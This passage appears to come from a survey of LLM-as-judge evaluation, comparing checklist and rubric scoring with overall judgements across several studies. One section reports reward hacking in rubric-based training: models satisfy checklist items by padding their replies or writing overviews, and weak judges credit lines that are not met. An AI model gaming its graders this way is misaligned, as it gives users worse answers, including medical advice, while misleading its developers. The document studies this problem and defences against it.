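*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions once for each request, and a small model answers them for each reply. The questions can contain part of the solution. For a request to find the 15th day after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the reply includes "Jan 9 2025", which a small model can check without working out the date. But if GPT-4o gets the date wrong, the small model will mark correct replies as failures.

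Small models also answer inconsistently. When Qwen2 1.5B answered WildBench's checklist questions three times, its answers varied on more than half of them. Wei and colleagues reduce this noise by using the probabilities of yes and no instead of the single word the model produces. If yes has a probability of 0.6 and no has 0.2, the question scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They also ask each question separately, because earlier answers in the same conversation influenced later ones. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as judge, their ranking of chatbots correlated with human preferences at 0.965, though this figure doesn't measure accuracy on single replies. The judging cost about 2% as much as it would with GPT-4o.

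### What the writer sees

A model that sees only the request may repeat it as questions. Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024), in *CHECK-EVAL*, give the model a reference text and ask for its key points. For a passage on climate change, one question the model wrote was whether the summary names burning fossil fuels as a primary cause. A list drawn from the reference shows what the candidate text left out. A second version draws the list from the candidate and checks it against the reference, which shows what the candidate added. A third version uses only the definition of a quality, much as CheckEval does.

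Reference-based lists avoid the main fault of ROUGE, since a paraphrase can still earn a yes. Like ROUGE, though, they penalize a good summary that selects different facts from those in the reference. The method also suits some qualities better than others. On pairs of Portuguese legal texts, scores from relevance lists correlated with the texts' similarity ratings at 0.58, while scores from fluency lists correlated at only 0.16 to 0.28. The low fluency correlations are unsurprising, since two texts can be equally fluent and have nothing in common.

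The checklist writer can be shown several answers of mixed quality instead of one good answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this approach with writing the checklist from the request alone. Four small models answered each request, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the checklists based on sample answers were judged better 56% of the time, and those based on the request alone 38% of the time. The clearest difference was in how often each item covered a single point, which was 90% with sample answers and 68% without them.

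Sample answers mattered even more in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time with no checklist, 42.9% with checklists written from the request alone, and 66.8% with checklists written after seeing eight sample answers. Ties may partly explain why the 42.9% is worse than guessing, because the method prefers an answer only if its score is higher, and vague checklist items are likely to give both answers the same score.

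### Splitting and filtering a list

Shen and colleagues then improve the list with a procedure they call Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

1. A model writes a first list after seeing eight answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a line, the model splits it into narrower lines, because a line that most answers pass does little to separate them.
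3. A filter deletes a new line if it favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. Another filter deletes lines that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The process stops when the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the average checklist grew from 7.4 lines to about 20. The filter in step 3 is based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer should win on every line, so it could delete a valid line about brevity just because GPT-4o's answer was wordier.

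Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with a bound on the judge's error. Let w be the weights of the lines, μ the average tendency of each line to favour the better answer, and Σ the covariance of the lines' errors. Under their assumptions, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−R/2), where

R = (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

For m equally weighted lines with the same μ, the same error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, this becomes R = mμ² / (σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)). Twenty independent lines give R = 20μ²/σ². If their errors correlate at 0.5, they give only 1.9μ²/σ², slightly less than two independent lines would. Adding lines therefore helps only if they measure different things. The method's final step, whitening, gives less weight to lines whose answers tend to be correlated, and it needs no human labels.

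The full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%. On a collection of 10,200 human preferences, it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 73.7%. But much of the JudgeBench gain depended on Gemini's sample answers, and accuracy was 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. The checklists may have given the judge information about the questions from a stronger model, as RocketEval's checklists do by design.

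Malaquias Junior and colleagues filter checklists only after they are complete. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 checklist lines for 1,000 Brazilian chatbot conversations, and the filters removed 34.9% of them. The removed lines were those that all 16 tested models passed or all failed, those that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and those whose answer changed when the judge ran again. With overall ratings, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. The figure was 14 with unfiltered lists and 16 with filtered lists. The filters used results from the same 16 models, which favors the filtered lists, so 14 is the fairer figure to compare with 7. These rank comparisons measure how well the judges agree with each other, not with people.

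### Weights and negative lines

TICK counts every line equally. In RLCF, the training method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the model that writes each list also rates each line's importance from 0 to 100. RocketEval can use replies that people have already scored to learn how to combine the lines, or take a plain average if there are none. The choice of weights mattered less than the choice of lines in Shen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where equal weights gave 70.0%, weights chosen by a model 72.4%, and whitening 73.3%.

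A list can also include faults that subtract points. Suppose a user asks about a new medicine, and the checklist has three lines:

- The reply warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug: +10.
- The reply lists three side effects: +5.
- The reply recommends more than the maximum dose: −8.

A reply gives the warning, omits the side effects and recommends too high a dose, so the first and third lines apply. HealthBench divides the points earned by the highest possible total, which includes only the positive lines:

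(10 − 8) / 15 = 0.13.

Rao and Callison-Burch use the same formula. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score differently, giving credit for every fault the reply avoids and dividing by all the weights.

| Reply | Points over positive total | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, dose too high | (10 − 8) / 15 = 0.13 | 10 / 23 = 0.43 |
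| No line applies | 0 / 15 = 0 | 8 / 23 = 0.35 |
| Only the dose is too high | −8 / 15 = −0.53 | 0 / 23 = 0 |

Under the second rule, an empty reply earns 0.35 for not recommending an overdose. Mahmoud and colleagues' own lists had no negative lines, so this didn't affect their results, but it makes scores from the two rules incomparable. HealthBench keeps negative totals until it has averaged all the conversations, then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch raise each negative total to 0 straight away, so once a reply's total has reached 0, further faults don't lower its score.

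### When a line should be graded

Some requirements are a matter of degree. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a yes/no line where there is a defensible threshold, and a few ordered, clearly described levels where the differences between them are meaningful. They tested both on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on the one yes/no line, factual accuracy, 87% of the time. On four graded lines, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93%of the time.

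Exact matches are easier to get with only two options, so these figures don't show that yes/no lines are more reliable. Naturalness had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), although its kappa gave partial credit for near misses. A language model also wrote the reference labels, and a second annotation covered only half of the conversations. The test did expose a weakness on a line about length, where the judge found 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

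### Ten methods in one system

Researchers usually test their methods for writing checklists with different models, prompts and data, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhou and Tan rebuilt ten published configurations in their AutoChecklist library, so developers can run them with the same models and combine one method's questions with another's scoring.

| Source of the questions | Configurations | New list for each request? | Score |
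|---|---|---|---|
| The request, sometimes with a reference answer | TICK, RocketEval, one version of RLCF | Yes | Share of yes answers; probabilities; weighted share |
| A contrast between better and worse answers | Two versions of RLCF, two other methods | Yes | Weighted share for RLCF; share of yes answers for the others |
| Qualities defined by experts | CheckEval | No | Share of yes answers |
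| Reviewers' comments | One method | No | Share of yes answers |
| People and models thinking aloud as they grade | InteractEval | No | Share of yes answers |

Zhou and Tan tested two of the methods that write a new checklist for each task, using 100 pairs of chatbot answers with one preferred answer in each pair. TICK scored the preferred answer higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. A version of RLCF that contrasts sample answers scored it higher in 70, lower in 16 and the same in 14. The difference is too small to favour either method.

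They also compared new lists with fixed ones on 100 authors' replies to reviewers of their conference papers. The task was to predict whether the reviewer would change the paper's rating, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed list based on expert-defined qualities scored 0.67, and one based on reviewers' comments scored 0.63. New lists scored 0.59 when written from the review alone and 0.53 when written by contrasting answers. The sample is small, but the result fits the reasoning behind CheckEval. All of these replies have a similar purpose, so a general list can capture what usually persuades a reviewer.

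### Checklists as training rewards

When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. Checklists extend this method to requests without one right answer. The usual alternative is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each answer a single score. RLCF, short for Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, works as follows:

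1. Qwen2.5 72B writes a weighted checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests.
2. The model in training, Qwen2.5 7B, writes two answers to each request.
3. The larger model scores each answer on each line from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the system averages the scores. Where code can test a line exactly, such as whether the letter R appears three times, the system averages in the program's result.
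4. The weighted average of the lines gives each answer its total.
5. The system keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one line, and trains the smaller model to prefer the answer with the higher total.

The questions are worded for a yes or no answer, but the judge grades each one on a scale. The table compares the results with those from Skywork, a leading reward model, and from the same 72B judge without a checklist.

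| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method tested that improved results on all five tests. The first three measure whether a model obeys explicit instructions, which is what the checklists reward. On the last two, which use general requests, the Skywork reward model did better than RLCF, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The claim that RLCF is better than reward models is therefore fair for following instructions, but not in general. The grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight high-end processors.

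Later work mostly updates the model while it generates answers. For each request, the model writes a group of answers, the judge scores them against the checklist, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B this way with their refined lists. On the hard part of HealthBench, the model gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment that spent about $12 on judging. Their model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same 81 requests they had used to choose the best checkpoint. With new answers and a different judge, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

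### When scores rise and answers get worse

A model in training can learn to satisfy checklist items without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. In the first RLCF experiments, some models wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the reply to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

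Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes, the first of which is a judge that marks checklist lines as met when they aren't. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had three stronger models check the lines that GPT-4o mini newly credited. On medical questions, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was crediting an answer that met only some of a line's requirements. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS 120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

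The second cause is the checklist itself, and a better judge doesn't remove it. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of requests when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Items that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight in these checklists. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so the model learned to add material. The evidence is correlational and models made all the judgements, but the changes are large enough to take seriously.

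Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the decline during training. On HealthBench's hard questions, a stronger judge's score for Qwen3 8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. They then ignored a random 30–50% of the checklist lines at each step, so that the model could not rely on any particular line. On science questions, where the decline was steeper, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but raised the peak only from 67.5% to 69.8%. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by stopping training at the right moment instead. Other researchers change the checklists themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective lines before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights lines during training in response to the model's errors.

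*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points, because easy lines can then make up for a missed critical one. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", a trained Qwen3 4B model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the lines physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text. Across the medical test, training raised the model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written lines fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In creative writing, however, two judges working without a checklist almost always preferred the trained model's responses.

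The proposed remedy sorts the checklist's lines into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every line in it and avoids a stated failure. The reply about the medicine in the earlier example would score 0 instead of 0.13 if its three lines formed one group. Grouping the lines raised the checklist score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' lines to 36.8, which is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% made almost no difference. But when the judge read the original checklist and gave the whole answer one score, training recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' lines, about as much as the new grouping did.

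## The case for one overall judgement

Defenders of the overall judgement argue that a capable model weighs criteria better than a formula does. They don't object to giving the judge criteria, and an instruction to rate an answer from 1 to 5 can name ten of them. They object to having the judge answer a question about each criterion and then using a formula to turn the answers into a score.

The formula can give misleading scores because qualities interact. As the fever example showed, points for easy lines can make up for a missed critical one. Chen and colleagues add that some criteria should count only if the output meets another one first. For example, a clear list of side effects is worthless if it describes the wrong drug. Making the right drug a required line fixes this case, but only if someone thought to include it beforehand.

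People who write checklists can't think of everything. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that doesn't correlate at all with the list's scores. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that any person holds such a standard, and it doesn't apply to lists that a model writes afresh for each request. Even so, a judge with a list may look only for what is on it.

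An overall judgement also takes less computation than a checklist. In a 2026 study by Jayarao and colleagues, rubrics improved judging only marginally and took more than eight times the computation. Models that reasoned before answering beat models that didn't by about 10 percentage points. On that evidence, a developer with a fixed budget should use a reasoning model as the judge before adding a rubric to the prompt.

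### Ratings and pairs in 2023

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for overall judgements. In G-Eval, the method of Liu and colleagues, the developer supplies the task and the definition of one quality, such as coherence. The model writes its own steps for assessing that quality, follows them while reading the text, and fills in a form with a rating. To break ties, the system then averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the score is

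0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2.

A summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 3.8, although its likeliest rating is also 4.

Chiang and Lee (2023) improved on this method in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*. They found that the self-written steps do not always bring ratings closer to human ones, but that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings, rather than give only a number, consistently raised their correlation with human ratings. CheckEval's advantage over G-Eval therefore shows only that it beat one way of asking for a rating, and probably not the best one.

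Pairwise judging became popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

The method's best-known weakness is that the verdict can depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude v1 for only 23.8%. When the verdict changed, all three mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run the judge once in each order and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which requires twice as many judgements.

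Newer judges seem less sensitive to the order of the answers. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, swapped the order of the answers in 20 to 25 pairs from each of three datasets, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 changed at most 4% of their verdicts. But those pairs were much easier to judge, because one answer was plainly better.

Zheng and colleagues also improved overall judgements without splitting them into separate criteria. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when the model reasoned step by step, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. A judge without a reference is still limited by its own ability. On the harder pairs of *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o picked the better answer only 56.6% of the time, even when it wrote its own answer first.

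### Thirty legal tasks

The best evidence that a checklist can miss what experts value comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks of the kind large law firms handle, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote work at three levels, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

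Fifty-one lawyers then graded the work. On about half of their tasks, they scored each piece against a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task, adding points for merits and deducting them for faults. On the rest, they compared the pieces two at a time.

| | Scoring with criteria | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
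| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ so widely because they pool many lawyers' judgements before ranking just three levels. Pooling can turn a small advantage on each comparison into a nearly perfect ranking. The second row, where the gap is about 13 points, is a better guide to the value of one judgement.

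All eight LLM judges that Yang and colleagues tested also matched the intended order more often when they compared pairs than when they scored. In GPT-5.4's scores, deductions cancelled out the extra points that better work earned. Removing the deductions made its scores considerably more accurate but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. The criteria rarely separated the levels, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties.

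Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force but find them hard to write down in advance. Length is another possible explanation, because the better work was usually longer. To test this, they ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which piece was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference for better work above chance. Removing that share from the 66.9% leaves about 55.7%, only slightly more than the 54.2% for scoring. This calculation is rough, because length may also help scoring, and thorough legal work may have to be long. Some LLM judges also favour longer answers. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred an answer padded with repetition in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9%.

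The study also changes two things at once. Lawyers see two pieces of work when they compare but only one when they score, so the gain may come from the comparison and not from judging the work as a whole. A judge could also use a checklist to compare two answers line by line, but the study did not try this.

### Six kinds of checklist, eight judges

A fairer test of splitting a judgement into checklist items keeps the form of the verdict the same. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues had the judge give an overall verdict in every condition. Before giving it, the judge wrote out its reasons if it had no checklist, or answered each item yes, no or not applicable if it had one. These answers guided the overall verdict, but it was not calculated from them.

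GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- a baseline prompt that asked for precise questions tied to the request;
- the same prompt with an instruction to consider what a correct answer would contain;
- a list half as long as the baseline;
- a list one and a half times as long;
- a baseline list that GPT-4o criticised and rewrote;
- the published TICK prompt, without its examples.

The second method can include part of the solution in the questions, as RocketEval does. If the request is to differentiate 2x² + 5x, one question can be whether the response arrives at 4x + 5.

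The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared 885 pairs of answers, some of them designed to mislead LLM judges, and rated 250 answers to 50 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged each case ten times. Furuhashi and colleagues also tested selective use, in which the system uses the checklist only when the ten verdicts without it disagree enough.

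| | 885 pairs | 250 rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selective use helped significantly | 20 of 48 cases | 0 of 48 cases |
| No checklist was the worst option | 6 of 8 judges | 0 of 8 judges |

Each of the 48 cases pairs one of eight judges with one of six kinds of checklist. The 20 successes were spread unevenly across the judges. Selective use helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B with all six kinds, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. It did not significantly help the other four judges with any kind. No kind of checklist was consistently best.

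For pairs, these results favour checklists more than the paper's sceptical title suggests. "No checklist" came last of seven options for six of the eight judges. If checklists made no difference, it would have come last for about one. But an option can come last by a small margin, and the gains for small judges were slight. For ratings, the study gives no reason to use a checklist. However, the ratings by the three experts correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones, so a better judge's advantage would have been hard to detect.

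Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist questions one at a time, with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge. In the checklists that had moved its verdicts away from the human ones, about 40% of the questions added to the gap, usually very little. They judged more than 85% of the most harmful questions to be reasonable, and take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. A defender of the overall judgement would say that reasonable questions can add up to a wrong verdict.

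One example supports using a single overall judgement. The task was to name the programming language of a line of code. Human raters gave the answer 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5 7B when it judged without a checklist. The checklist included whether the answer recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C, and the syntax as typical of C-style languages. The task required neither explanation, but Qwen2.5 7B rated the answer lower when it used the checklist.

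### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang's study asks a narrower question and gives a clearer answer. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each of which takes a single call to the model:

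- **Candidate split:** list the claims in the candidate and check each one against the reference.
- **Overall:** weigh correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, ignore style, and do not break the answer into claims.
- **Reference split:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Both splits:** list and check the claims on both sides.

The prompts had the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, but Zhang did not limit how much the judge wrote. Zhang took 200 questions from each of three collections. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, ASQA's are ambiguous and a full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI's each have a list of answers. Zhang made two candidate answers per question. One copied the reference answer word for word. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a misconception. For ASQA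 and QAMPARI, it gave only the first half of the correct answers.

The table shows the percentage of labels each judge got right.

| Collection and judge | Candidate split | Overall | Reference split | Both splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
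| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.5 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – | – |

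On ASQA, the candidate split did 7 to 16 points worse than the overall prompt, and the reference split did 12 to 21 points better. A judge that called every candidate supported would score 50%. With the candidate split, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite came close to doing that, recognising only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers.

The reference split used 28–29% more tokens than the overall prompt on ASQA, which seems justified by the gain. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more and gained almost nothing, because the overall prompt was already nearly perfect. Splitting both sides used even more tokens and never matched the reference split on ASQA.

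A question about the carmaker Saipa shows why it matters whether the candidate or the reference is split into claims. The reference lists five of Saipa's cars, and the candidate names two of them. Splitting the candidate gives two claims, both correct, so the share supported is 2/2 = 1. Splitting the reference gives five claims, of which the candidate covers two, so the share is 2/5 = 0.4. Opus 4.6 judged this candidate supported with the candidate split, but partially supported with the reference split and with the overall prompt. Checking only the claims in an answer cannot show what the answer leaves out, but it can catch a misconception, because the false claim is in the answer. This would explain why the candidate split did at least as well as the overall prompt on TruthfulQA, with a statistically significant lead for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

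The comparison on ASQA was slightly uneven because the overall prompt mentioned completeness and the candidate split did not. Zhang therefore wrote a version of the candidate split that also mentioned it. On 50 ASQA candidates, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with the new version, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the overall prompt.

The overall prompt includes a field where the judge lists unsupported or missing points. In a more revealing check, Zhang kept the overall instructions but replaced this field with the candidate split's lists of claims. Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, close to the 78% and 58% they scored with the candidate split. These drops are only four or five candidates out of 50, but they suggest that much of the overall prompt's advantage came from making the judge write down what was missing, which is much like giving it a checklist with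 one good item.

All of this assumes that an incomplete answer deserves a lower label. Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand. Nine that Zhang accepted, all from ASQA, had originally been labelled incomplete. One of these gave December 6, 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, but left out when Congress had passed it.

| Correct labels out of 60 | Candidate split | Overall | Reference split |
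|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, original labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6, Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

With Zhang's labels, the candidate split moves ahead of the overall prompt, and the reference split drops from first to last. The candidate split leads by only one or two answers, which is too few to show which prompt people would prefer, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the change in order shows that the ranking can depend on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

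The reference split also did less well on model-written answers. Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answer 50 ASQA questions, then cut each answer short to make an incomplete version. The reference split accepted only 19–36% of the full answers, and it did worse than the overall prompt for two of the three judges. The complete and incomplete labels are unreliable, because some full answers did not cover the reference and a quarter of the shortened ones differed from the originals only by an added full stop. But the result fits the known weakness of reference-based lists, which penalise good answers for choosing different facts from the reference.

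### What checklist advocates reply

Many developers have reasons besides accuracy for using a checklist. Malaquias Junior and colleagues object that a single number hides the reasoning behind it and requires a strong judge to combine everything reliably. An overall judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may be incomplete. One of Zhang's questions asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The candidate gave the date but left out the later start of work on the arch. In its overall verdict, Opus 4.6 noted the omission, called the detail supplementary, gave the answer 4 out of 5 and labelled it partially supported. A reader can't tell how the judge got from the omission to the label. With a checklist, as in the Creed example, the reader can see which answer lowered the score. Yang and colleagues accept that their lawyers' preferences show which piece of work is better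 but not why.

Advocates of checklists also expect them to give steadier results with weaker judges. *RubricRAG* (2026) cites RocketEval's results with small models. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In that study, three Claude models of different sizes graded reports on security problems in artificial cloud systems. When a report needed the top mark on a five-point scale to pass, Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. Requiring a perfect mark is a harsh rule, but the three models clearly applied different standards for giving one. With six handwritten yes/no checks, each model passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports.

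A free verdict, with no criteria, failed differently. Every judge passed every correct report, but Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that had missed a security problem, because it had no instruction to look for omissions.

Some studies also find that structured judging is more accurate. In *Thomson* (2026), a single overall score had a correlation of only 0.35 with expert judgement. Scoring against criteria drawn from a model answer to each question closed most of the gap between that judge and human experts. The method separates precision from coverage, much as Zhang's two splits do, and like the reference split it needs a good answer to start from. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) also finds structured judging better, specifically on tasks that depend on logic.

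### An experiment to settle it

Most of these comparisons change both the information the judge is given and the way it answers, since a checklist usually contains information that the overall prompt lacks. Asgari and colleagues come closest to separating these two changes. They gave Sonnet 5.5 the same checks in three forms and counted how many correct security reports passed under each.

| Checks | Yes/no list | One paragraph, one verdict | Each check rated 1 to 5 |
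|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

All six versions caught every flawed report, so the form hardly mattered on this task. The content mattered a great deal, because the model-written checks required things the task had not asked for, such as advice on how to fix the problems.

The form of the checks did matter on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. The judge passed 41% of the faithful texts when it was given ten checks as a yes/no list, and 75% when it was given the same ten as a paragraph. One check ruled out conclusions that go beyond the source, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it, because combining several passages into an answer takes some inference. When the judge read the checks as a paragraph,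 it was less likely to fail a good answer over one borderline inference. Defenders of the overall judgement would predict this, but the higher pass rate is an improvement only if the judge still catches the unfaithful texts.

The yes/no list was also scored strictly, with a single no failing the text. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good texts pass. In the security task, only 5.6% of correct reports passed another model-written list, but 69.4% passed when one no was allowed. Shorter lists also did better. On RAGTruth, the average of the share of faithful texts passed and the share of unfaithful texts caught was 68% with ten checks, 85% with three, and 84% with a free verdict and no checks.

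An experiment that settled the matter would have to separate the criteria, the splitting, the scoring rule and the extra computation. It could run five versions of each judge on the same outputs:

| Version | What the judge does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a free verdict | The starting point |
| B | Reads the criteria as a paragraph and gives one verdict | The criteria, compared with A |
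| C | Answers each criterion, then gives one verdict | The splitting, compared with B |
| D | Answers each criterion, and a formula computes the verdict | The formula, compared with C |
| E | Repeats B until it has cost as much as C, and takes the majority verdict | The computation, compared with C |

Several people who had not seen the criteria would label the outputs, following a written standard that says whether omissions count. Some of the flaws would have to be kinds that the writer of the criteria could not have foreseen, because otherwise the test would not address the main objection to lists. The researchers would choose the formula in D using separate outputs, use weak and strong judges from several companies, and report false accepts and false rejects separately. Whether the judge reads the criteria together or one at a time probably matters less, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs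 as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reached the same main conclusions either way.

The experiment does not need to be large. Suppose B and C disagree on 15% of the outputs and one of them is right 5 percentage points more often. About 470 outputs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asgari and colleagues used 160 outputs from RAGTruth, and Furuhashi and colleagues had 885 pairs. If C beat both B and E with the strongest judges, splitting would be worthwhile even for them. If C beat them only with weak judges, splitting would mainly be useful for making cheap judges good enough.

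## The case for testing every judge against human labels

Some researchers doubt that either checklists or overall judgements will be better on every task. They consider any judge untested until someone has compared its verdicts with correct labels for the kind of output it will grade, and they think each new task, prompt or model requires a new comparison.

Bavaresco and colleagues make this case with JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 sets of human labels (distinct from JudgeBench, the collection of answer pairs). They asked 11 models to reproduce the labels. The models did well on some sets and badly on others, depending on the quality they were judging, whether the human labellers were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A developer therefore can't simply look up whether a model is a good judge. Chehbouni and colleagues question the more basic assumption that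 a model's scores can stand in for human ones. According to *LLJ Cards*, people often assume a judge is validated because earlier studies used it, then apply it to new tasks without testing it again.

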